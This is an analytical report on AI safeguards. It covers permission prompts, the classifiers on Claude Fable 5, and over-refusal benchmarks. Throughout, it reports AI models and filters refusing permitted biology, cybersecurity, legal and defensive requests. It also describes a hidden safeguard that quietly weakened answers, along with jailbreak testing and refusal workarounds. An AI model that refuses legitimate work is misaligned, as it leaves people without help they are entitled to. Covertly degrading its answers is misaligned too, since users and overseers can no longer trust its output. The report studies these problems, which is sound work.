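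Some of these users may have good reasons. Bypass mode is much safer in an isolated container, where the agent can't reach anything important. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, so some have replaced prompts with another kind of supervision.

Even if fatigue drove every one of these users to bypass mode, they would have no less oversight than if the prompts had never existed. For prompts to be worse than no oversight, they would have to cause some further harm.

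People who are tired of prompts may turn off better checks too. For example, a broad rule written to silence prompts could also keep commands from reaching the classifier, so Anthropic suspends such rules whenever auto mode is on. Writing rules in advance may also be a poor substitute for reviewing actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules the participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model.

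Prompts may also make people feel safe, so they give the agent riskier work or more access. Economists call this risk compensation, and it wouldn't have to be large to cancel the benefit of prompts. Suppose that the testers' 13.6% block rate applies to real users and that a quarter of dangerous commands arise in bypass sessions. Out of 1,000 dangerous commands, users would block 13.6% of the other 750, or 102. If feeling safe increased the number of dangerous commands by about 11%, prompts would prevent no harm overall. At the 5% block rate seen after 50 prompts, an increase of about 4% would be enough.

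Nobody has measured whether prompts have this effect, so the claim that they are worse than no oversight is unproven. There is better evidence that they are worse than the classifier, which caught far more of the planted commands and interrupts people less often, giving them fewer reasons to turn it off. Anthropic also cut the number of prompts by 84% by running Claude Code in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network.

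Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning new users to start with prompts, auto mode or no checks, and counting serious harm and completed work in all their sessions, not just the flagged ones. The group with no checks would need disposable copies of projects, or some other way to limit the damage. The analysis should keep users in their original groups even if they later change modes. Otherwise, if a user switched to bypass mode because of the prompts, any harm that followed would count against bypass mode, and the prompts would look safer than they are.

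A smaller experiment could test the first step of the argument, that fatigue makes people turn off checks. Anthropic could randomly give some users fewer prompts for routine commands and see whether fewer of them switch to bypass mode.

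## Safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic uses classifiers to check what people ask its models for, as well as what an agent does on someone's computer in auto mode. When it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, the classifiers for user requests sent almost every biology request to a weaker model, because Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could help someone develop a biological weapon. This affected high-school students and vaccine researchers as well as would-be terrorists. Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers several times.

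Anthropic also offers the same model to vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. This provides a no-intervention baseline, but Anthropic has published only a little of it.

### How the classifiers work

Each classifier is an AI system, smaller than Fable, that reads the conversation and decides whether Fable may answer. To build one, Anthropic writes a set of rules, called a constitution, describing what to block and what to allow. The company then creates training examples that follow the rules, trains the classifier on them, and has people and programs try to get past it. The classifiers check everything Fable reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block.

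Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, describes the two stages of the cybersecurity check. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, screens all traffic. Traffic that looks related to cybersecurity then goes to a separate language model, and whether it is blocked depends on both results.

This design comes from earlier research at Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited people to attack a model guarded by an early set of classifiers. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. An improved set raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. (The 3,000 hours of attacks were on the early set, so they don't show how well the cheaper one resists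 people.)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. It uses probes that need little computing to decide which exchanges to check more closely. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computing needed to run the full classifier on every exchange.

Fable 5's classifiers intervened far more often. At launch, Anthropic said they did so in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but most of the gap is probably because Anthropic chose to block more. Its earlier biology classifiers had covered only a narrow set of questions about weapons.

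Anthropic's explanations divide requests into four groups:

| Group | Example from biology | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Help with making a biological weapon | Block |
| Dual-use (useful for good or harm) | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Block |
| Safety margin (very probably harmless) | Many everyday health questions, at launch | Block anyway |
| Clearly harmless | Questions far from any dangerous topic | Allow |

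The safety margin means deliberately blocking requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that each request is dangerous. Without a margin, it might block everything above 50%, and with a wide one, everything above 1%. A wide margin catches dangerous requests that the classifier scores too low. It also weakens jailbreaks, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it made the margin much larger than for any earlier model.

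Anthropic's use of "false positive" leaves out some of the harm from blocking. If a vaccine researcher asks a harmless question about growing a virus, Anthropic counts the block as correct because the classifier is meant to block such questions, but it is a false positive under this report's definition. A drop in Anthropic's false-positive rate is therefore weak evidence that professional biologists can use the model.

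### A launch that blocked school biology

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by an anonymous tester, measured how broad the first classifiers were. The tester gave 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic test, to both Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handled Fable 5's blocked requests.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|
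| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the questions blocked on Fable 5 was about natural selection in giraffes. With 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, but blocking every high-school question is hard to explain away. (The true rate for such questions is probably above 78%.)

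According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the safeguards would hold back research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

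### The safeguard that users couldn't see

Anthropic told users when a classifier blocked a biology or cybersecurity request, but another safeguard worked without notifying them. If someone asked for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable 5 would answer but make its help less effective. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

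Researchers noticed the hidden safeguard within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports their objections. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else's. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use visible filters and mostly criticized the hidden safeguard.

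Anthropic apologised the day after the launch and said it would make the safeguard visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) gives Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. According to the company, people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false positives, which allowed Anthropic to launch sooner.

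That reasoning is based on the number of false positives and leaves out how much harm each one does. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the question or use another product, but a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it. If a visible block wastes five minutes and a hidden one leads to an eight-hour day of debugging, the hidden safeguard does the same damage with about one-hundredth as many mistakes. A hidden safeguard also gives users reason to suspect every disappointing answer, including those it didn't affect.

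The change addressed the secrecy but not Howard's objection. Flagged requests now go openly to a weaker model, but Anthropic still decides who can use its best model for this work. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether. Anthropic argues that blocking these requests keeps it from helping the developers most willing to break its terms of service move faster. The restriction also hinders Anthropic's competitors, and there is no public evidence that it has prevented any harm.

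### Five months of revisions

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

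Anthropic's tests suggest that the new classifier prevented little harm directly. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. A block prevents harm only if the attacker can't easily get the same help elsewhere. The classifier may have helped end the export controls, which had made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the government required the classifier.

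In early August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students could ask about biology again, and patients could ask about their lab results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use requests, but it did not publish miss rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced protection, or by how much.

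Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Some of this reduction came from a rule change that let Fable search source code for vulnerabilities, though it still couldn't write exploits for them. The classifier still blocked more defensive coding than the one on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, because Anthropic again chose a wider safety margin.

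The latest revision came with Fable 5.2 on November 9. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1. If all these reductions were measured the same way, 100 cybersecurity blocks in July would now be about 16, and 100 biology blocks at launch would now be about 9. But the September figure covers only Claude Code, while the November figures also cover two other products.

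Anthropic still doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology. Scientists can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme. Anthropic has also extended the biology restrictions to its cheaper Opus line. Opus 5 doesn't switch to another model for biology questions, but its successor, Opus 5.5, has classifiers similar to Fable's, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

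### What a fallback saves

In Vals AI's results, falling back to another model lowered Fable 5's score much less than refusing would have. Fable 5 scored 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. The score fell to 55.6% when Vals AI counted each block as a failure. Opus 4.8 therefore gave correct answers to 37.6% of the test's questions after they were blocked. Because Fable 5 itself answered 55.6% correctly, at most 44.4% of the questions were blocked, so Opus 4.8 got at least about 85% of the blocked ones right.

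The classifiers reduce performance more on harder tasks. Anthropic published results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on coding tasks, for the same model with two levels of safeguards. The model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, with Opus 4.8 finishing the tasks that triggered Fable's cybersecurity classifier. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that fired on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this benchmark, so chance may account for part of the gap. The comparison is still the closest thing to a public test of Fable with and without its classifiers.

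The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, where the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Developers who connect their software to Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request returns no answer. If a program isn't built to handle that, one harmless sentence about chemistry can stop a long job.

### What the classifiers would have to prevent

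Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the classifiers' net effect, but an invented example shows what it depends on. Suppose that on an average day:

- People start 1,000,000 sessions with Fable, and 10 of them are truly dangerous.
- The classifiers catch 90% of the dangerous sessions, which is 9.
- They wrongly flag 4% of the harmless sessions, or about 40,000.
- Each wrongful fallback costs the user $5, or about five minutes of a professional's time.
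- Each dangerous session, if nobody stopped it, would have a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to a $1 trillion catastrophe that the user couldn't have caused with other tools. Catching one therefore averts $100,000 of expected harm.

Weighting recoveries and disruptions by their value, as before, gives

net effect = 9 × $100,000 − 40,000 × $5 = $700,000 a day

Changing the assumptions gives these results:

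| Assumptions | Harm averted per day | Loss to users per day | Net effect per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $900,000 | $200,000 | +$700,000 |
| Catch rate of 50% | $500,000 | $200,000 | +$300,000 |
| Loss of $20 per fallback | $900,000 | $800,000 | +$100,000 |
| False-positive rate of 0.6% | $900,000 | $30,000 | +$870,000 |
| Catastrophe chance of 1 in 1 billion | $9,000 | $200,000 | −$191,000 |
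| Catastrophe chance of 1 in 1 billion and false-positive rate of 0.6% | $9,000 | $30,000 | −$21,000 |

Whether the classifiers do more good than harm depends on the chance of catastrophe. They break even if that chance is about 1 in 45 million, but well-informed people's estimates could easily differ from that by a factor of 100 in either direction. The number of dangerous sessions affects the result in the same way and is about as uncertain. Anthropic can measure false positives and users' losses much more precisely, but even if it cuts false positives by 85%, as in the table, the classifiers still do more harm than good if catastrophe is unlikely enough.

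The example also shows that a classifier can be far better than nothing and still be too broad. A narrower version might catch 80% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flag 0.6% of harmless ones. Its net effect would be 8 × $100,000 − 6,000 × $5, or $770,000 a day, compared with $700,000 for the broad version. The wider margin catches one more dangerous session a day, worth $100,000, but costs users another $170,000. The severity of a catastrophe justifies having a classifier, but justifying a wide margin requires evidence about the extra cases it catches.

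### Who bears the cost

The fallback rate can average 4% even when nearly every session in one profession is blocked. Suppose biologists account for 20,000 of the million sessions, and 95% of theirs, or 19,000, fall back. They would hardly ever get an answer from Fable. The other 21,000 fallbacks would be spread over 980,000 sessions, a rate of only 2.1%.

The same thing happened in Vals AI's tests. Counting blocks as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the company's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but moved the model from second place to 94th on the science questions.

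Averages can also understate the loss per fallback, because a biologist who needs the strongest model for a difficult analysis may lose much more than five minutes. If each of the 19,000 biology fallbacks costs $50 and the others still cost $5, users lose about $1.06 million a day, which is more than the $900,000 of harm averted. The net effect in the first row of the table would then become negative.

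### Better or worse than which alternative?

Releasing Fable 5 with classifiers rather than unfiltered lowers the risk of catastrophe but deprives biologists and security professionals of useful help. Whether this is a good trade depends on the unknown chance in the example. Anthropic argues that the possible harm is large enough to justify many false positives, and it found in tests that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else.

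Anthropic says the alternative to a very broad biology classifier was to hold Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Compared with that delay, the classifiers added benefit, because people in other fields could use the model sooner. If Anthropic had waited for the August biology classifier, these users would have lost about 39 days of access, not counting the 19 days when Fable 5 was suspended. Biologists would have lost almost nothing. Releasing the model early also brings some extra risk, because no classifier catches everything.

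If Anthropic really would have waited, this comparison supports launching in June with crude classifiers, but it becomes less relevant with each month that they stay in place. Once a more precise classifier is ready, the relevant comparison is between the crude classifiers and that one.

Blocked users lose little but time compared with using the older model, Opus 4.8. Biologists would have used Opus 4.8 before June, and it still answered their requests when Fable 5's classifiers blocked them. The blocks do have small drawbacks. Anthropic now charges for certain requests that it blocks before Fable writes anything, including biology requests, and charges separately for the fallback answer. Some customers also find the interruptions annoying enough to look elsewhere, according to one company founder quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*.

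So the classifiers probably left few people worse off than before Fable 5 existed. The strongest complaint is that biologists missed out on help they could have had, which matters most if Fable can do research that Opus can't. Anthropic's own results suggest that it can. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time.

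### Attacks that never happened

As with guardrails on agents, the number of blocks doesn't measure how many attacks the classifiers averted. Even Anthropic, which can read many of the blocked requests, doesn't know what the people who sent them would have done next. Some attackers may also never have tried because they expected a block, and attacks that were never attempted can't be counted.

Tests by hired attackers are better evidence of the catch rate. Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 without finding one, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. In one of Anthropic's evaluations of Fable 5.1, the classifiers flagged all the harmful cybersecurity examples. These results support a high catch rate, but they don't measure how many real users are dangerous or how much damage they would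 do.

There is also little public evidence about what happens to blocked users. Anthropic reports how often the model switches, but not whether people then finish their work, give up or move to a competitor. If frustrated biologists leave, the fallback rate will drop, which will look like an improvement.

Anthropic could measure much of this loss without giving anyone dangerous help. It could run blocked requests that experts judge to be harmless on both Mythos and the fallback model, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Publishing the results by profession would show how much the classifiers reduce the quality of answers for virologists as well as for the average user. Turning off the classifiers for a random sample of live traffic would reveal more about what users do next, but that sample would include some of the people the classifiers are meant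 to stop.

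## Over-refusal in models trained to decline harmful requests

Developers also train models themselves to decline harmful requests, so a model may refuse a request that no classifier blocks. This training tends to make models refuse harmless requests too. For example, a model may refuse to tell a programmer how to "kill a Python process" because the wording resembles a question about killing an animal, even though the programmer only wants to stop a frozen program.

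A developer can switch off a classifier and see what the model does without it. A trained-in refusal is part of the model, so the no-intervention baseline is much harder to build.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem in three small models. They trained each on 20,000 ordinary requests with answers and 1,000 harmful requests with refusals. Afterwards, two of the models refused more than 90% of harmful test prompts and the third refused more than 75%. But the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

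Training a model to refuse one prompt, x, also changes how likely it is to refuse another prompt, x′. The change is roughly proportional to K(x′, x), which measures how much the same adjustments to the model affect its output on both prompts. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look harmful throughout training. A model that learns to refuse "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" therefore becomes more likely to refuse a manager who asks how to eliminate jobs. The chance of refusal temporarily rose to about 10% even for ordinary requests, such as describing how a hurricane forms.

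Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced over-refusal partly to the stock apology that opens most training refusals ("I'm sorry, but I cannot..."). They trained models on 256 safety examples, with or without the apology, and kept the explanation of why the request was harmful in both versions. After training with apologies, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of a set of harmless prompts and refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training without them, it answered 71% of the set.

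### Substitutes for the missing baseline

The closest substitute for a no-intervention baseline is the same model before safety training. Lu and colleagues could use one, as could Kim and Kim, because both teams did the safety training themselves. Outsiders rarely have access to such a version of a commercial model. Developers also mix safety training with other training, so an earlier version may differ in more than its refusals.

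Another approach is to write matched prompts that ask for the same kind of help but differ in how dangerous the answer would be. These show whether refusals depend on the danger or the wording, but not what the model would have done without safety training. Researchers can also give the same prompt to other models. If one answers it well, the request was answerable, but the models may differ in ability as well as in caution.

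Some products use both a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a separate classifier, so researchers need to record which one stopped a request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to six models. With Claude Opus 5, a classifier stopped 794 prompts and the model refused another 790. Switching off the classifier would show what happens to the first group but not the second.

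### XSTest and OR-Bench today

Röttger and colleagues released XSTest, the first benchmark dedicated to over-refusal, in 2023. It has 250 handwritten harmless prompts that look dangerous. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with 80,000 machine-written prompts of the same kind. The six models Jordan tested in August 2026 refused only 0.4 to 2.8% of the XSTest prompts, so XSTest is close to saturated.

The models refused 6.2 to 32.8% of the 1,319 prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench. Opus 5 refused 6.2%, and its classifier blocked another 17.4%. On FalseReject, a newer benchmark, refusals ranged from 15.2 to 45.2%. A good score on XSTest therefore doesn't show that a developer has solved over-refusal. XSTest's prompts are also public, so developers can train on them, as Lu and colleagues did with all 250.

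These rates depend on the labels. A benchmark may count as harmless some machine-written prompts that a model should decline, just as some of the "correct" programs given to code reviewers were wrong.

### Refusing more does not mean protecting more

In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas, in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both refusals of harmless prompts and harmful answers in 21 open-weight models. These are some of their results on OR-Bench:

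| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be between about −0.46 and 0.41, so a moderate trade-off is still possible. OR-Bench found a trade-off among 32 earlier models, in which safer models tended to refuse more harmless prompts.

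Lu and colleagues' results are compatible with a near-zero correlation between how often models refuse harmful prompts and how often they refuse harmless ones. When the researchers trained one model for longer in the same way, both refusal rates rose together. Developers who train their models differently can still get very different combinations of the two rates.

The refusals also affect some users more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. When a user said they were proud to be Jewish, an older version, Llama-3-8B, declined to produce anything discriminatory.

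*RefusalBench* tests whether models' refusals of biology requests depend on how dangerous the requests are. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design, where the prompts in each set request the same task with different targets. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds to a human protein (benign), to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline) or to a bacterial toxin on a US government list of dangerous agents (dual-use). The researchers gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times. They also wrote 15 openly harmful control prompts that any safe model should refuse.

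| Model | Benign refused | Borderline refused | Dual-use refused | Harmful controls refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

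Opus 4.7 refused benign prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt and harmful control, so Opus 4.7 couldn't improve on those, and its extra caution was almost entirely harmful on this test.

Weidener and colleagues score each model by its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on benign prompts. Grok scores highest with 79 points, and Gemini scores 13. But the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. For example, a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment for poisoning. If only the harmful control prompts count as requests to refuse, Gemini's score rises to 92, close to Grok's 97. Much of the ranking therefore depends on whether a model should help with legitimate research on dangerous agents.

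The Claude results may also reflect more than the models' training. Every Claude refusal of a harmful control came back as a content-filter message, and nearly all the refusals in the main test cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues therefore interpret the results as measuring Anthropic's whole service, including any filters outside the models.

### When a legitimate reason makes refusal more likely

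*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that giving a good reason for a sensitive request, as users naturally do, can backfire. The study tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024, on 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers.

Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused more often when students said that they were authorised, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders):

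| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| No authorisation stated | 11.6% |
| Authorisation stated | 21.8% |
| The authorised requests, reworded to remove the statement | 13.7% |
| Attack-related word such as "exploit", no authorisation stated | 28.7% |
| Attack-related word, authorisation stated | 50.0% |

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to distrust claims of authorisation because attackers make them too. That could be sensible, since a model can't check who is typing. But such a claim is evidence of an attack only if attackers make it more often than honest users do, and if honest users make it more often, it should make the model less suspicious.

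The first two rows don't show that the statement caused the refusals, because students may explain themselves mainly when a request sounds bad. The rewording test is better because it keeps the task the same, but it also changed other things. In one student's request for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, "to train our cyber athletes" became "to enhance our skills". The researchers also don't report resending the original requests unchanged, which would show how many refusals disappear by chance.

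The counts are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 130 requests stated authorisation, so rewording removed about ten refusals. The 50% figure is consistent with five refusals out of ten requests.

The method of counting refusals is also a problem, because a program searched the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a complete and helpful answer about malware. Results from a human check of 200 answers imply that 35 of the 100 the program had flagged were not refusals, and that it had missed 5 refusals. This casts doubt on the finding that models most often refuse the most important defensive work, such as securing systems (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%).

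*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, an October 2026 study by Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, provides stronger evidence that a stated role can cause refusals. The study tested four small models on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench about subjects such as violence and illegal acts, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". Adding a legal role made three of the models refuse 2 to 20 times as often. Two of these, Gemma 4 and Apertus, refused more often after a lawyer's introduction than after an instruction to ignore their content restrictions. The fourth model, Qwen 3, rarely refused.

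The researchers then asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real Swiss criminal judgments. When the user claimed to work for a supreme court, Llama 3.1's refusal rate in English rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Apertus was affected mostly in French, where its refusal rate rose from 1.1% to 19.3%. Gemma 4, which had reacted to legal roles on the OR-Bench prompts, refused almost no paragraphs with or without this claim.

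Together, the two studies make it likely that stating a legitimate role backfires with some models. They tested only models from 2024 or models small enough to run on one computer, so the effect on the strongest current models is unknown.

### Are defenders worse off than with no safeguard?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals may help attackers by weakening the people who defend against them. The argument needs four premises:

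1. Models refuse legitimate defensive requests.
2. These refusals weaken the defence.
3. Attackers can get the same help elsewhere.
4. Defenders can't.

The competition data support the first premise, though the exact rate is uncertain. The second premise is plausible, because a defender under attack has little time to try again, but nobody has shown it. Campbell and colleagues say they calculated whether teams that met more refusals scored worse, which would have been direct evidence, but they don't report the result.

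They offer no data for the third premise either, but other studies give it some support. In *RefusalBench*, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one of 75 attempts to get help with the harmful controls, though Weidener and colleagues did not assess whether the answers would have been useful to an attacker. People can also download open-weight models and retrain them to stop refusing. The premise is weaker for the most capable models, which may offer help that is unavailable elsewhere.

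The fourth premise is the hardest to support, because defenders can use the same alternatives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the students' requests and Llama only 6.6%, so switching to Llama could have avoided about two thirds of the refusals. But some defenders can't switch, because their employer allows only approved tools or their data is confidential. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, for instance, runs its own internal AI system. An automated defence agent may also be unable to rephrase a request or choose another model.

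The third and fourth premises are in tension. If other tools are good enough that refusals don't hinder attackers, they are probably good enough for most defenders too. The argument is strongest where rules restrict only the defenders.

An invented example shows how much depends on what people do after a refusal. Suppose that a model refuses 90% of attackers' requests and 12% of defenders'. If 95% of the refused attackers find equally good help elsewhere, the refusals stop 4.5% of attack requests, which is the recovery rate. If 80% of the refused defenders get help by rephrasing or switching, 2.4% of defensive requests go unanswered, which is the disruption rate. Say that stopping one attack request is worth 100 times as much as answering one defensive request. The break-even share of attack requests is then

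p\* = 0.024 / (0.045 × 100 + 0.024) ≈ 0.5%

The safeguard helps if more than about one request in 190 comes from an attacker. But if every refused attacker finds equally good help elsewhere, the recovery rate is zero, and the safeguard does harm no matter how many attackers there are.

### What people do after a refusal

A refusal rate doesn't measure what happens to people after they are refused. Some lose only a minute rewording the question to get the answer, but those who give up or act without advice may lose much more.

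Repeating a refused prompt rarely helps. Jordan sent refused prompts, except those from the harmful sets, back to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, only 2 to 15% of the prompts got a mixture of answers and refusals, though looser ways of counting raise this to between 22 and 35%.

Asking for an explanation of the topic instead of usable material, such as instructions or code, works much better. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests this way, and the models consistently answered 263 of the new versions. But an explanation may be of little use to someone who needed the code.

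Following a refused request with a milder one can make one model more likely to answer and another less likely. Jordan tested this with requests for an opinion, such as which of a group of institutions is worst at admitting mistakes. Opus 5 answered 29% of these when asked directly and 66% after it had refused a more extreme version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 25% to 2%. A user who has learned to get past one model's refusals this way may get fewer answers by trying the same thing with another.

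Those tests show what users could achieve by persisting, but not how many do. Research on real users mostly measures their reactions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found in an experiment that people rated every kind of refusal worse than a full answer and disliked partial answers least. Some people interviewed for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, felt insulted or watched when a chatbot misread their intentions. One had been talking about how alcohol affects people as they age, and the chatbot took it as a request for medical advice. Another wanted the chatbot to ask what a person means before refusing.

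When someone mentions thoughts of suicide, chatbots generally recommend a crisis line or another source of human help. This is a referral rather than a refusal, but safety tests often count it as a success without measuring what happens next, which matters most in a crisis. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review, found no research that followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or whether they sought help. It cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing.

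People referred to a crisis line may also have already decided against using one. Of 74 participants in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, 49 had never called a crisis line. The most common reason for not planning to use one was a belief that it wouldn't help. A referral therefore can't count as help received, though this small study doesn't show that the belief is correct.

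*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. The chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in its first reply, and the simulated user then declined up to ten times. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through almost all ten. The chatbots asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of the replies that urged the user to seek help.

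The chatbots would all have scored about equally on a test of only their first replies. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one dropped the referral sooner. It is unknown whether this is worse for users, since repeating a referral may drive some people away and dropping it may leave others without help. The study had no human participants, so it can't show which happens more often.

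### Did fixing over-refusal make models less safe?

The simplest remedy is to change the training examples. When Kim and Kim removed the stock apologies, over-refusal fell a great deal and harmful answers rose slightly:

| Model and measure | With apologies | Without apologies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmless XSTest prompts answered | 39% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: harmful prompts answered (two test sets) | 2% and 2% | 2% and 6% |
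| Mistral-7B: harmless XSTest prompts answered | 49% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B: harmful prompts answered (two test sets) | 1% and 0% | 4% and 6% |

Harmful answers did not increase on average in a separate group of tests that included jailbreak attempts. In the worse of Llama's two results, the change produces 32 more answers per 100 harmless prompts and 4 more harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts. If harmless-looking requests are 100 times as common as harmful ones, the model gives 800 more useful answers for each extra harmful one. This would be a good trade for most subjects, but perhaps not for biological weapons.

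Before teaching the model to refuse, Lu and colleagues used contrastive training to push apart its internal representations of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that look harmful. Refusal training on the first kind should then affect the second kind less. They report that this reduced over-refusal and preserved the safety gains. But they used the XSTest prompts in both training and testing, so results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the method generalises.

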